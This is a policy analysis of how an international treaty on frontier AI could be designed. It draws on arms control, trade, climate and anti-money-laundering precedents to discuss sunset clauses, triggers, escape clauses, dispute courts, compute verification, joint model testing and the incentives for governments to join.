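Some treaties end on a fixed date unless the parties renew them. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos explains why in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). Governments often don't know how an agreement will divide the gains between them. If they must commit forever, those that fear a bad deal will refuse to sign or bargain for years over the terms. A limited term lets them try the agreement, see who benefits, and then renegotiate. Her main example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to be permanent, but Italy, West Germany and others were unsure how much they would lose by giving up nuclear weapons. The parties compromised on a term of 25 years, and in 1995 they extended the treaty indefinitely.

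Her argument fits frontier AI well, because no government can know whether a testing rule will mostly slow its own companies or its rivals'. A three-year term would make a treaty easier to sign. But a short term weakens the treaty near its end, because a threat to end cooperation does little to deter a government that expects the treaty to lapse within weeks. The parties should therefore decide on renewal at least a year before the treaty expires. If they don't, it can lapse with no replacement, as New START did in February 2026.

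A review date is safer, since the old rule stays in force if the talks fail. The Net-Zero Framework, for example, would have had a review every five years. Compute thresholds are an exception, because a threshold left unchanged gets weaker. An AI treaty could instead make its threshold fall automatically unless the parties vote to slow or stop the decline. The threshold would halve every five months if Ho and colleagues' estimate of sixfold annual gains is right. A government that wanted looser rules would then have to win a vote, whereas with a fixed threshold it would only have to delay one.

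### Automatic triggers

A treaty can also set out in advance what happens when a model crosses a capability threshold. Baker suggests requiring states to warn each other at that point, or after a security incident. A stronger version might require a government to notify the others within 72 hours if a trial shows that a model lets novices complete most of the steps in making a pathogen. The government would also have to block the model's release for 60 days while two foreign institutes repeat the trial. The block would then end unless the parties voted to extend it.

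Agreeing to a trigger in advance helps because governments don't yet know whose model will set it off. Once a company has built such a model, its government has a strong reason to argue for delay. The UN Security Council used this idea in its 2015 resolution on the Iran nuclear deal. If a party to the deal reported serious non-compliance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany made such a report in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later over Russian and Chinese objections.

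An AI trigger would be harder to operate, because a government could avoid it by not running the trial or by running it badly. The drafters could set a lower warning threshold, such as a model passing written biology tests, that would oblige the government to run the full trial by a fixed date. There would be false alarms, but at this stage they would require a few weeks of laboratory work and would not block a release. Scholefield and colleagues would go further and give an international network of AI safety institutes the authority to pause development when risks are unacceptable. That would cover dangers the drafters had not anticipated, but governments would have to trust the institutes' judgment.

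### Paying for an exception

Trade agreements have long had escape clauses, which let a party break a rule temporarily without leaving the treaty. A WTO member can raise a tariff above its legal maximum if a surge of imports seriously injures a domestic industry, but only for a limited time, and it may have to compensate the exporters.

Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001) that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach and sustain. In their model, two governments gain from low tariffs, but pressure from domestic industries varies unpredictably. Without an escape clause, a government under extreme pressure breaks the agreement, and cooperation may collapse. The clause lets it raise its tariff for a while, accept a penalty, and then return to the agreement. Governments that know they will have this option are more willing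 to promise deep tariff cuts. The penalty is essential because governments would otherwise claim exceptions all the time.

The incentive formula, in which a government keeps a promise when B < p × L, shows how much a government should lose by using an escape clause. In the earlier invented case of a testing treaty with inspections, the gain from a breach is 10 and the expected loss is 18. Suppose that once in ten years an emergency raises the gain to 40. Without an escape clause, the government complies for nine years and cheats in the tenth. If it would lose 15 by using the clause, it doesn't use it in ordinary years, because 15 is more than the gain of 10. In the emergency it uses the clause openly, because 15 is less than the 18 it would expect to lose by cheating. Any loss between 10 and 18 would have the same effect.

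With weak monitoring, the expected loss from cheating is only 9, so no price for using the escape clause works. If the price is above 9, a government will cheat instead, and if it is below 9, the government will use the clause every year. An escape clause therefore needs good monitoring to make a treaty deeper.

Some evidence supports the theory. *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, a 2008 paper by Jeffrey Kucik and Eric Reinhardt, found that countries with domestic laws allowing duties on unfairly cheap imports, a common way to escape trade commitments, were more likely to join the world trade system and accepted lower maximum tariffs. Countries that pass such laws may differ in other ways, so the finding probably overstates the laws' effect, although Kucik and Reinhardt tried to correct for this.

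In an AI treaty, an escape clause might let a government release a model before testing is finished, for example to help defend hospitals during a large cyberattack. The government would have to tell the other parties within a day and give their institutes immediate access. The treaty could then bar the same developer from releasing its next model for six months, a penalty harder to ignore than a fine. A general national security exception that let each government judge its own case would carry no penalty.

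The theory behind escape clauses assumes that the parties can go back to how things were. A government can reverse a tariff increase the next year, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are on the internet. Escape clauses are reasonable for testing periods and reporting deadlines. They make little sense for a rule against publishing the weights of a model that helps people build biological weapons, because a single exception could do all the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

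### Suspension and withdrawal

The right to leave is the most general form of flexibility. Like an escape clause, it makes signing less risky. The objection is that an agreement barely binds anyone if parties can leave at short notice, and North Korea is the standard example. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which a party can leave on three months' notice. In 1993 it announced its withdrawal, then suspended the announcement a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it declared that it had only one day of notice left to give, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon.

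Exit clauses can make this harder. The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines requires six months' notice, and if the departing state is at war when the notice expires, it stays bound until the war ends. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice in 2025 while they were at peace. Ukraine, which was at war, could not leave and announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention. The convention has no provision for suspension, and neither did New START when Russia suspended it in 2023. If a treaty has no rules on suspension, a party can stop complying and still claim to be a member, so an AI treaty should specify who may suspend which duties and for how long. It should also require inspections to continue during a suspension, when the other parties most need them.

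The notice period for leaving matters more for AI than for landmines. Training a frontier model takes months, so a state that could leave on three months' notice might prepare a forbidden training run in secret, give notice, and finish the run soon after its duties ended. If it had to give a year's notice and allow inspections until the last day, its rivals would have time to respond, and it would gain much less by leaving. An even longer period would deter cheating more but would discourage some governments from joining, especially those that fear a rival outside the treaty will get ahead. They might accept the longer period if it shortened automatically whenever a state outside the treaty crossed an agreed capability threshold.

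## Who checks compliance and who settles disputes

If a treaty's notice period depends on whether an outsider's model has crossed a capability threshold, someone has to determine whether it has. States can rely on their own intelligence agencies or delegate the job to a third party. A treaty can give that party the power to inspect, to judge, or to make and update rules, and it can grant any one of these without the others. Bradley and Kelley warn that arguments about one power may not apply to another. For example, many governments have let inspectors into their nuclear plants, but the United States disabled the world's main trade court partly because it thought the judges had started making rules.

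### Judging trade disputes

Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, panels of experts ruled on complaints. A ruling took effect only if every member agreed, so the losing country could block it. Even so, the legal scholar Robert Hudec, who traced GATT complaints up to 1989, found that about nine in ten valid complaints brought the complaining country at least partial satisfaction. But blocking surged in the 1980s. *The Evolution and Utilization of the GATT/WTO Dispute Settlement Mechanism* (Chang 2007) suggests that whether a government blocked a ruling depended partly on how legally controversial the ruling was.

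The WTO reversed the rule in 1995, so a ruling now takes effect unless every member, including the country that won, objects. Losing countries gained the right to appeal to a permanent Appellate Body. If the loser still doesn't comply, the winner can retaliate with tariffs up to an amount that arbitrators set.

Bernhard Zangl's *Judicialization Matters!* (2008) compared how the United States and the European Community handled similar disputes with each other under GATT and the WTO. It found that they followed the procedures more consistently under the WTO, though not in every case. Two disputes that spanned both periods show the difference.

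One dispute concerned a tax break that the United States gave its exporters in 1971. A GATT panel ruled against it in 1976, but the members did not adopt the ruling until 1981, and in 1984 Congress replaced the tax break with a similar one. The EU challenged the replacement at the WTO and won the appeal in February 2000. Congress passed another version, which the WTO also ruled against, and arbitrators let the EU retaliate against about $4 billion of trade a year. The EU started raising tariffs in March 2004, and Congress repealed the tax break that October.

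The other dispute was over Europe's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. When the United States could not get a GATT ruling, it imposed 100% tariffs on some European goods in 1989 without permission, then blocked a panel on those tariffs. It won at the WTO in 1998 and asked to retaliate against $202 million of trade a year, but arbitrators allowed only $117 million. The EU endured the retaliation for years and kept its ban, but the WTO did stop each side from deciding for itself how much retaliation was fair.

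These are only a few disputes between two trading powers, and the WTO brought new trade rules as well as new procedures. Governments already satisfied most valid complaints under GATT, so stronger judges probably helped mainly in hard cases where the loser would have vetoed the ruling.

WTO judges are slow, and they do not award damages for the past. President George W. Bush put tariffs on imported steel in March 2002. The United States lost its appeal in November 2003 and Bush lifted the tariffs in December, but by then American steelmakers had had about 20 months of protection. A treaty on frontier AI with the same timetable would let a developer release several untested models before its government lost the case. A tribunal for AI would need the power to order a provisional halt to a release within days.

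### Appeals into the void

The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019. It should have seven members, three of whom hear each case. Their terms began to run out in June 2017, and by December 2019 only one member was left, according to METI's *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, a Japanese government account. The United States, which had blocked replacements, argued that the judges missed deadlines, reopened factual findings that belonged to the panels and treated their own past decisions as binding precedent.

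A country that loses before a WTO panel can still appeal, but nobody is there to hear the appeal, so the ruling never takes effect. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". Governments had done this with 32 rulings by April 2025, according to WTO figures in *Appellate Body*, an online encyclopedia article. In 2022, Indonesia appealed a ruling against its ban on nickel ore exports, which the EU had challenged, and kept the ban. The United States appealed when panels rejected its claim that steel tariffs protected national security, and again after a ruling on tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act, as RFD News' *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement* reported.

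The EU, China, Brazil, Canada, Australia and others agreed in 2020 to send appeals between themselves to arbitrators instead. *Appeals After the Appellate Body* covers the first three years. Arbitrators decided two appeals, over Colombian duties on frozen fries and Turkish rules on medicines. In two other disputes, over European steel and Costa Rican restrictions on avocados, the parties had agreed to arbitrate any appeal, but neither side appealed. Thailand and the Philippines used a facilitator to help settle a long dispute over cigarettes. The award in the fries case favoured the EU but did not end the dispute, and in 2024 the EU returned to the WTO to argue that Colombia had not fully complied.

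Governments still use the WTO's panels. *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026) records a modest rise in new cases, though the 2025 tariff increases may explain it better than confidence in the system does. Third World Network reported that at a WTO meeting in 2026 the United States again rejected a proposal from 130 countries to fill the vacancies.

The paralysis shows that some governments will avoid rulings when they can. It does not show how far compliance has fallen overall, because governments choose which rulings to appeal and presumably pick the ones they least want to follow. The same selection effect likely applies to the arbitration scheme, since the countries that joined are likely to be those that meant to accept rulings anyway.

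One member could disable the WTO's Appellate Body because choosing judges required consensus. An AI treaty could avoid this by letting judges stay in office until the parties replace them, or by drawing arbitrators from a list fixed in advance. A great power could still ignore the court, but it would have to do so openly.

### Inspecting weapons

A judge can do little without evidence, and some treaties assign nobody to collect it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the convention's main sponsors, had a veto.

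The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, eventually employing tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes disguised as civilian ones. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and American officials suspected a leak but could not prove it. A senior Soviet scientist who defected in 1989 described the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

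The Chemical Weapons Convention created a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members must declare their weapons and destroy them while inspectors watch, and the OPCW makes routine visits to chemical plants. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents that members had declared. The United States and Russia finished years after the treaty's final deadline, but the inspectors could confirm how much was left at each stage.

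The inspectors were less successful with weapons that governments did not declare. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The OPCW kept finding gaps in its declaration, and OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine after Syria joined. The 2018 Salisbury attack, which Britain blamed on Russia, came less than six months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile.

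Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state at short notice. No government had done so by 2025, perhaps because a request is a public accusation and would embarrass the government that made it if inspectors found nothing. An AI treaty should therefore rely on routine and random visits, which don't require one government to accuse another.

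Inspectors explain only part of the difference between the two conventions. Congress had ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985, years before the chemical weapons treaty. Biological weapons are also harder to find, because a small laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity from a tiny sample. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had far more access to Iraq than any treaty would give them, yet they needed four years to get Iraq to admit to an offensive biological programme. They did it partly by accounting for materials. Iraq had imported tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, much more than its hospitals could use, and could not explain where they had gone.

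The IAEA had learned a similar lesson from Iraq's nuclear programme. Before 1991 its inspectors regularly visited the research centre at Tuwaitha and confirmed that the declared nuclear material was still there. They did not look into neighbouring buildings, where Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb. The IAEA had the right to request special inspections of undeclared sites but had never requested one.

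Governments then strengthened the system by confirming that the IAEA could use intelligence from member states and demand access to suspicious sites. Inspectors also began to test surfaces for traces of nuclear material. Samples from North Korea soon suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it claimed. In 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Although the inspectors had not seen the hidden plutonium, the refusal was informative.

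The Additional Protocol, an optional agreement adopted in 1997, gives inspectors wider access, including to any building on a nuclear site, sometimes at two hours' notice. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but a state that plans to cheat can decline to join. The IAEA's inspections of Iran under the 2015 deal built on these powers.

### Peer review and the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) inspects countries and updates its own rules without a treaty. The G7 created it in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its standards are detailed but have no legal force, and teams of officials from other countries review how well each country applies them. Countries with serious gaps go on a public "grey list" until they fix them, and the worst cases, such as North Korea, go on a blacklist. In the notation for legalisation, this arrangement is {-,P,d}.

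The FATF's lack of legal form lets it act quickly, because its members do not need to ratify its recommendations. When terrorists attacked the United States in September 2001, only four countries had ratified the UN's 1999 treaty against financing terrorism. By the end of October, the FATF had issued eight new recommendations on the subject.

Grey-listing can be expensive even though the FATF imposes no fines, because banks and investors treat listed countries as riskier. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country is listed. However, *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows* (Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, 2017) found no general effect of listing on international bank flows. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to pass laws against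 financing terrorism.

Laws on paper may also change little. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers seeking anonymity and sent more than 7,400 emails to firms around the world that set up companies. International standards require such firms to identify their customers. In nearly half of the replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and they were no more careful when the email mentioned the standards.

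The grey list also has little influence over the most powerful countries. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States the lowest possible rating for identifying the real owners of American companies, but never grey-listed it. Even if it had, hardly any banks could have avoided the dollar the way they can avoid a small economy.

Peer review could still be useful for AI. Foreign officials could check whether a government's testing institute has enough staff, gets models before release and acts on bad results. A poor review might persuade cloud companies or investors to be careful with a small country that hosts large data centres. It would affect the United States or China much less, because other countries want their developers and chips.

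### What an AI inspector could see

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries can make a safety pact without trusting each other, as long as each is confident enough that the other is also constrained. That confidence would have to come from something an outsider can observe. At present, even domestic regulators mostly rely on what developers tell them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on companies' own compute figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

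Chips are the easiest thing to count because few companies make the best ones. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the special memory they need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines needed to manufacture them. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre, much as the IAEA tracks uranium.

Existing chips are harder to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses estimates from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but the data centres it had located held only 15% of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites with public records, so a government with spies and legal powers would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten still conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

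Satellites can find large data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this works reliably for sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, such a site would need about 29 days to train a model with 10^25 operations and about 290 days for 10^26. Satellites are therefore much more useful for checking a rule at the higher threshold. As training becomes more efficient, the runs that matter will need fewer chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail.

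Inspectors at a known data centre would want to know what the chips are doing. Power meters can show that the chips are busy, but can't distinguish AI training from other work that uses a lot of power, such as climate simulations. Ansari reports that software for classifying computing work has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but only when the operator was cooperating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a more robust method called compute accounting. The operator declares every job, inspectors check a sample by rerunning parts of it on computers that both sides trust, and the parties work out whether the remaining unexplained computing time would be enough for a forbidden training run.

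Suppose a site has 10,000 chips and runs for 90 days, which gives 21.6 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, about 1.1 million are unexplained. At the same speed as before, the chips could perform 1.6 × 10^24 operations in that time, well short of 10^25. But if ten such sites each had 5% unexplained, the total would exceed 10^25, so inspectors would have to add up the unexplained chip-hours across a whole country rather than assess each site separately.

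A test result can be hard to verify even with an inspector in the room. Scher and Thiergart point out that the inspector has to know that the model under test is the one the company will release, both sides have to protect their secrets, and the test has to measure something important. Better inspection cannot solve the last problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise distinguishes whether a developer followed a technical rule from whether the rule makes anyone safer.

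### What is ready now

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for computing that uses thousands of chips over several months. One uses security features built into chips, two use devices attached from outside, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself, so that a failure in one would not ruin the system. The layers that rely on people need little preparation, but the technical ones would probably not stop a determined state until engineers have built them and tried hard to break them.

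Ansari rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms and found that those most needed for a treaty were the least mature. The table combines these ratings with the judgments of Baker and colleagues and of Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to declared data centres, with cameras | How many chips are there, and whether they stay | Usable now |
| Satellite images and power records | Whether large undeclared sites exist | Usable now for large sites |
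| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | False declarations, hidden projects | Usable soon; effectiveness unclear |
| Registry of new chips | Whether new chips reach monitored sites | Near-term |
| Remote checks of a chip's location | Roughly where the chip is | Near-term in software; stronger versions need research |
| Devices that record data traffic | Evidence of what a cluster did | Designs need building and testing |
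| Cryptographic records of training | Whether a declared run happened as described | Needs research |
| Counters inside chips | How many operations each chip performed | Needs research |

Counters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, according to estimates that Ansari cites, and another four years to spread widely enough. If the work began in January 2027, the counters would be in general use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Devices outside the chip may be quicker to develop. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready to fit to existing chips within two years. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler device that would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world and record the traffic for later checking. The design is still schematic, and someone would have to assess the recorded evidence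 to decide whether there had been a breach.

Ansari argues that the hardware a treaty relies on must reveal tampering but doesn't have to prevent it. The IAEA's seals work this way. A broken seal gives inspectors a reason to ask questions, though it does not prove that a government has stolen uranium.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about an early agreement than Ansari's table of ratings suggests, because they think physical access can often replace missing technology. An inspector who is allowed to enter a data centre, count the chips and watch the cables does not need a counter inside every chip. This is true, but governments are more reluctant to give access than anything else, and the technology matters mainly because it would let them reveal less.

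Some Chinese and Western researchers are now working on verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) examines how the two countries could turn broad goals into specific claims that the other side can check. It compares verification based on oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure, and concludes that finding arrangements both sides accept will take more research and testing. Such joint work is useful even before any treaty, because neither country is likely to trust a device that only the other has examined.

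### Inspection and secrecy

A frontier model's weights may be worth billions of dollars, and a copy fits on a few hard drives. A data centre may also serve the military. Governments therefore have good reasons to keep foreign inspectors out, even if they have no wish to cheat.

The fear of spying has a basis in history. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that the United States had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Two years later the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would expose company secrets and defensive research without catching cheats. The chemical treaty's negotiators dealt with the same fear through "managed access", which lets a plant cover equipment and switch off screens unrelated to the inspection. The inspectors' instruments can also be set to show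 only whether a banned chemical is present.

An AI version would let inspectors learn only the answer to an agreed question. Some chips already have sealed areas that run only approved code and hide the data inside from everyone, including the chip's owner. In principle, a foreign institute could run its tests there without seeing the weights or revealing the test questions to the developer. But Ansari notes that these features did not yet work across many chips at once, as a frontier model requires, and that nobody should assume they would withstand a state with physical access to the hardware.

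Until then, inspectors could watch tests on the developer's own premises, on computers with no outside connection, and leave with only the scores. Governments could rehearse this with an older model whose secrets are no longer valuable.

Baker and colleagues also warn against devices that can both monitor a chip and switch it off. Whoever controlled the switch could shut down another country's hospitals and banks along with its AI laboratories. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Many governments would probably still refuse the devices, so an inspectorate is more likely to win acceptance if it can only inspect and report.

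### The network of national institutes

The nearest thing to an international inspectorate for AI is a network of national testing institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members include the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. In late 2025 it took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members have tested models together and found that small differences in method can change the results, which matters if anyone uses a score to accuse a government of a breach.

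The network has no power to inspect or judge. Most of its members test models only when developers let them, although the EU's AI Office can demand information and access under the AI Act. An institute may also be reluctant to fail its own country's leading company. Other fields deal with this problem by bringing in outsiders. The FATF does not let a country review itself, and OPCW inspectors do not inspect their own countries. Institutes could start by inviting one or two foreign colleagues to each major test. The British and American institutes could agree to do this without a treaty, and would learn which secrets need protection.

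Including China in joint testing would be harder but more valuable, since American and British testers already have ways to check one another. Chinese testers and their American and British counterparts could begin with models whose weights are already public, so that neither side risks having secret weights stolen. If their scores differed, they could find out why before the results had any consequences.

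### AI agents that obey treaties

A more radical idea is to build compliance into the AI itself. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states deploy AI agents that follow their instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. For example, if two governments had agreed not to launch cyberattacks on each other's hospitals, an agent would refuse an order to launch one, even from its own military. Other states might then need less intrusive monitoring, because they would not have to watch every order a government gives.

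This would make some breaches harder to carry out, much as a speed limiter stops a driver from speeding, but it would not raise the chance of exposure or the resulting loss in the incentive formula. It could also handle more situations than a speed limiter, since an agent can read a treaty's text and apply it to cases its drafters never imagined.

But other states would have to know that the agents a government deploys are the ones that follow the treaty. This is the same problem as confirming that a released model is the one that was tested, and it needs the same inspectors or devices. The proposal therefore still requires verification, but of a government's software rather than its orders. A government could also give the forbidden job to people, or to an agent it never declared. The proposal sets aside agents that private companies deploy, which would leave out most of today's frontier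 developers.

The technology is uncertain too. Scher and Thiergart think developers could probably make current systems follow agreed principles after a few years of research, but that doing so with much more capable systems may be extremely difficult. A treaty-following agent also has to interpret the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* considers having agents apply the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation, or follow special rules and the decisions of an arbitral body. The second option seems safer. If each country trained its own agents to interpret the text, each would in effect judge its own compliance, and a dispute that diplomats now argue over for months could lead to thousands of conflicting actions before anyone noticed.

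## Which countries would join, and at what price

A treaty's courts and inspectors have authority only over the governments that join, and its terms affect which ones do. Suppose that thirty governments would sign an agreement to publish test results for frontier models, twelve would sign one that delays every release by two months, and four would sign one that caps training (the numbers are invented). Stronger terms shrink the membership, which can make the terms pointless. If four governments cap training and a fifth does not, the fifth country's developers can build the models that the others gave up. Governments that foresee this will ask for weaker terms or refuse to sign.

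### Kyoto and Paris

Governments have tried both ends of this trade-off in climate policy. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave industrialised countries binding limits on greenhouse gases for 2008 to 2012, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels. Its compliance committee had an enforcement branch. A country that exceeded its limit would have to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%, and could not sell emission permits in the meantime. In the notation for legalisation, Kyoto was roughly {O,P,d}.

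The Kyoto Protocol set no emissions limits for developing countries, including China. Five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that exempted them. Bill Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Canada ratified it and promised to cut emissions to 6% below the 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17% above it. Canada gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011 and left a year later, before the protocol's compliance committee could penalise it for missing its target.

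The penalty was weak even for countries that stayed. It reduced a country's limit for the next period, but the country had yet to negotiate that limit and could ask for a looser one or refuse to accept any. Japan and Russia remained parties but took no limits for the second period. The amendment that set those limits entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took full part in Kyoto's first period met their limits, nine of them by acquiring permits or credits from abroad. The collapse of industry in formerly communist countries made compliance much easier. Meanwhile, the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012, mostly in countries without limits. Downs and colleagues warned that a high compliance rate may only show that a treaty requires little.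 Kyoto required more than that of at least some members, but it set limits for too few countries.

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each party has a legal duty to submit an emissions target every five years and to report on its progress, but it chooses the target itself and has no legal duty to meet it. In the last hours of the talks, American officials had "shall" changed to "should" in the clause on economy-wide targets for rich countries, because a binding target might have needed the Senate's consent. The compliance committee cannot punish anyone. Nearly every state joined, including China, India and the United States.

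The Paris Agreement's easy terms did not keep the United States in. President Trump announced in 2017 that it would leave, although the agreement's notice rules delayed the exit until November 2020. President Biden rejoined three months later. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second exit took effect a year later. In January 2026 he also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention, and only parties to that convention can belong to the Paris Agreement. But no other country left after the first American exit, even though the United States is the second-largest emitter.

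National climate targets have slowly become more ambitious. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the UN Environment Programme expected policies to lead to 3 to 3.5°C of warming this century. In late 2025 it estimated 2.8°C under existing policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if every government fulfilled its pledge. Cheaper solar panels and batteries account for part of the improvement, and nobody knows how much the agreement contributed. Only about a dozen of the 195 parties submitted their new targets by the February 2025 deadline.

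An agreement with many members and weak commitments suits climate policy better than it would suit some AI rules. Warming depends on total emissions, so a country that makes half its promised cut still helps. But a ban on publishing models that help people make pathogens could fail the first time someone outside the agreement publishes one.

### Why joining has to pay

The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that treaties have to be self-enforcing because nobody can force a state to join or stay. In a self-enforcing treaty, no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

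A simplified version of his model has ten identical countries. When one country restrains itself, it loses 2.5 and each of the ten, itself included, gains 1. No country would do this alone. If two did it together, each would gain 2, which is still less than the 2.5 it loses. If three did, each would gain 3, for a net gain of 0.5. None of the three wants to leave, because the other two would then stop restraining themselves. But a fourth country has no reason to join, because it gains 3 by staying out and would have a net gain of only 1.5 if it joined (4 minus 2.5). Membership stops at three, although each country would have a net gain of 7.5 if all ten joined.

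If each country lost 9.5 by exercising restraint, members would be better off only if all ten countries joined. All ten would then join, but each would have a net gain of just 0.5. Barrett concludes that such treaties attract many members mainly when cooperation brings little benefit.

Trade restrictions can change this. Suppose each member again loses 2.5 through restraint, but the three members stop trading with outsiders, and each outsider loses 2 as a result. The fourth country now gets 1 by staying out and 1.5 by joining, so it joins. Each later country also gains 0.5 by joining.

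The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer used this method. It banned members from importing CFCs from non-members starting in 1990, and from exporting CFCs to them starting in 1993. Later restrictions covered products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. These bans would have hurt nobody if only a few small countries had joined, so the protocol could not take effect until at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. South Korea, which exported both cars and appliances, joined in 1992, partly to protect its trade.

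China and India, which had large home markets, wanted money as well. In 1990 the parties created a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of giving up the chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since provided more than $4 billion. Developing countries also got ten extra years to meet the limits.

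The Montreal Protocol was easier than Barrett's hard cases, because the United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if nobody else did, and chemical companies were developing substitutes. Limiting frontier AI may be harder than his model suggests, because a country that stayed out would benefit from the safety that other countries' restraint provides and would also get ahead of them commercially and militarily. The penalty for staying out, or the reward for joining, would have to outweigh both advantages.

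### What the main governments want

The United States has rejected global rules in public while negotiating with China. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). A day later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that concerns about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council...*). But that same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

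These positions are compatible if Washington mainly objects to giving other governments a vote over American companies, which a channel to Beijing does not do. But Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", so he may not want limits on development even from a bilateral deal.

According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi Jinping called in July for coordination, human control of AI, and shared governance rules and technical standards. So far, none of this has required China to give anything up. The concessions China wants in return are clearer. Roytburg lists looser American controls on chip exports among Xi's main requests at the September summit. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI organisation, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments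 of denial of technology".

The United States and China have at least agreed on some wording. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' announcements of the September dialogue and incident channel, which match almost word for word, except that the Chinese one refers to "AI" and the American one to "super intelligence". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

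Many middle powers want an international institution for AI. The leaders who signed Finland's Call for Control in September asked UN members to explore creating one, and Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared the task to regulating the atom. Most of these countries have no leading developer, so they would give up little by accepting strict rules and would gain a say over risks that American and Chinese companies impose on them. Their support is therefore weak evidence that countries with leading developers, which would give up more, will join.

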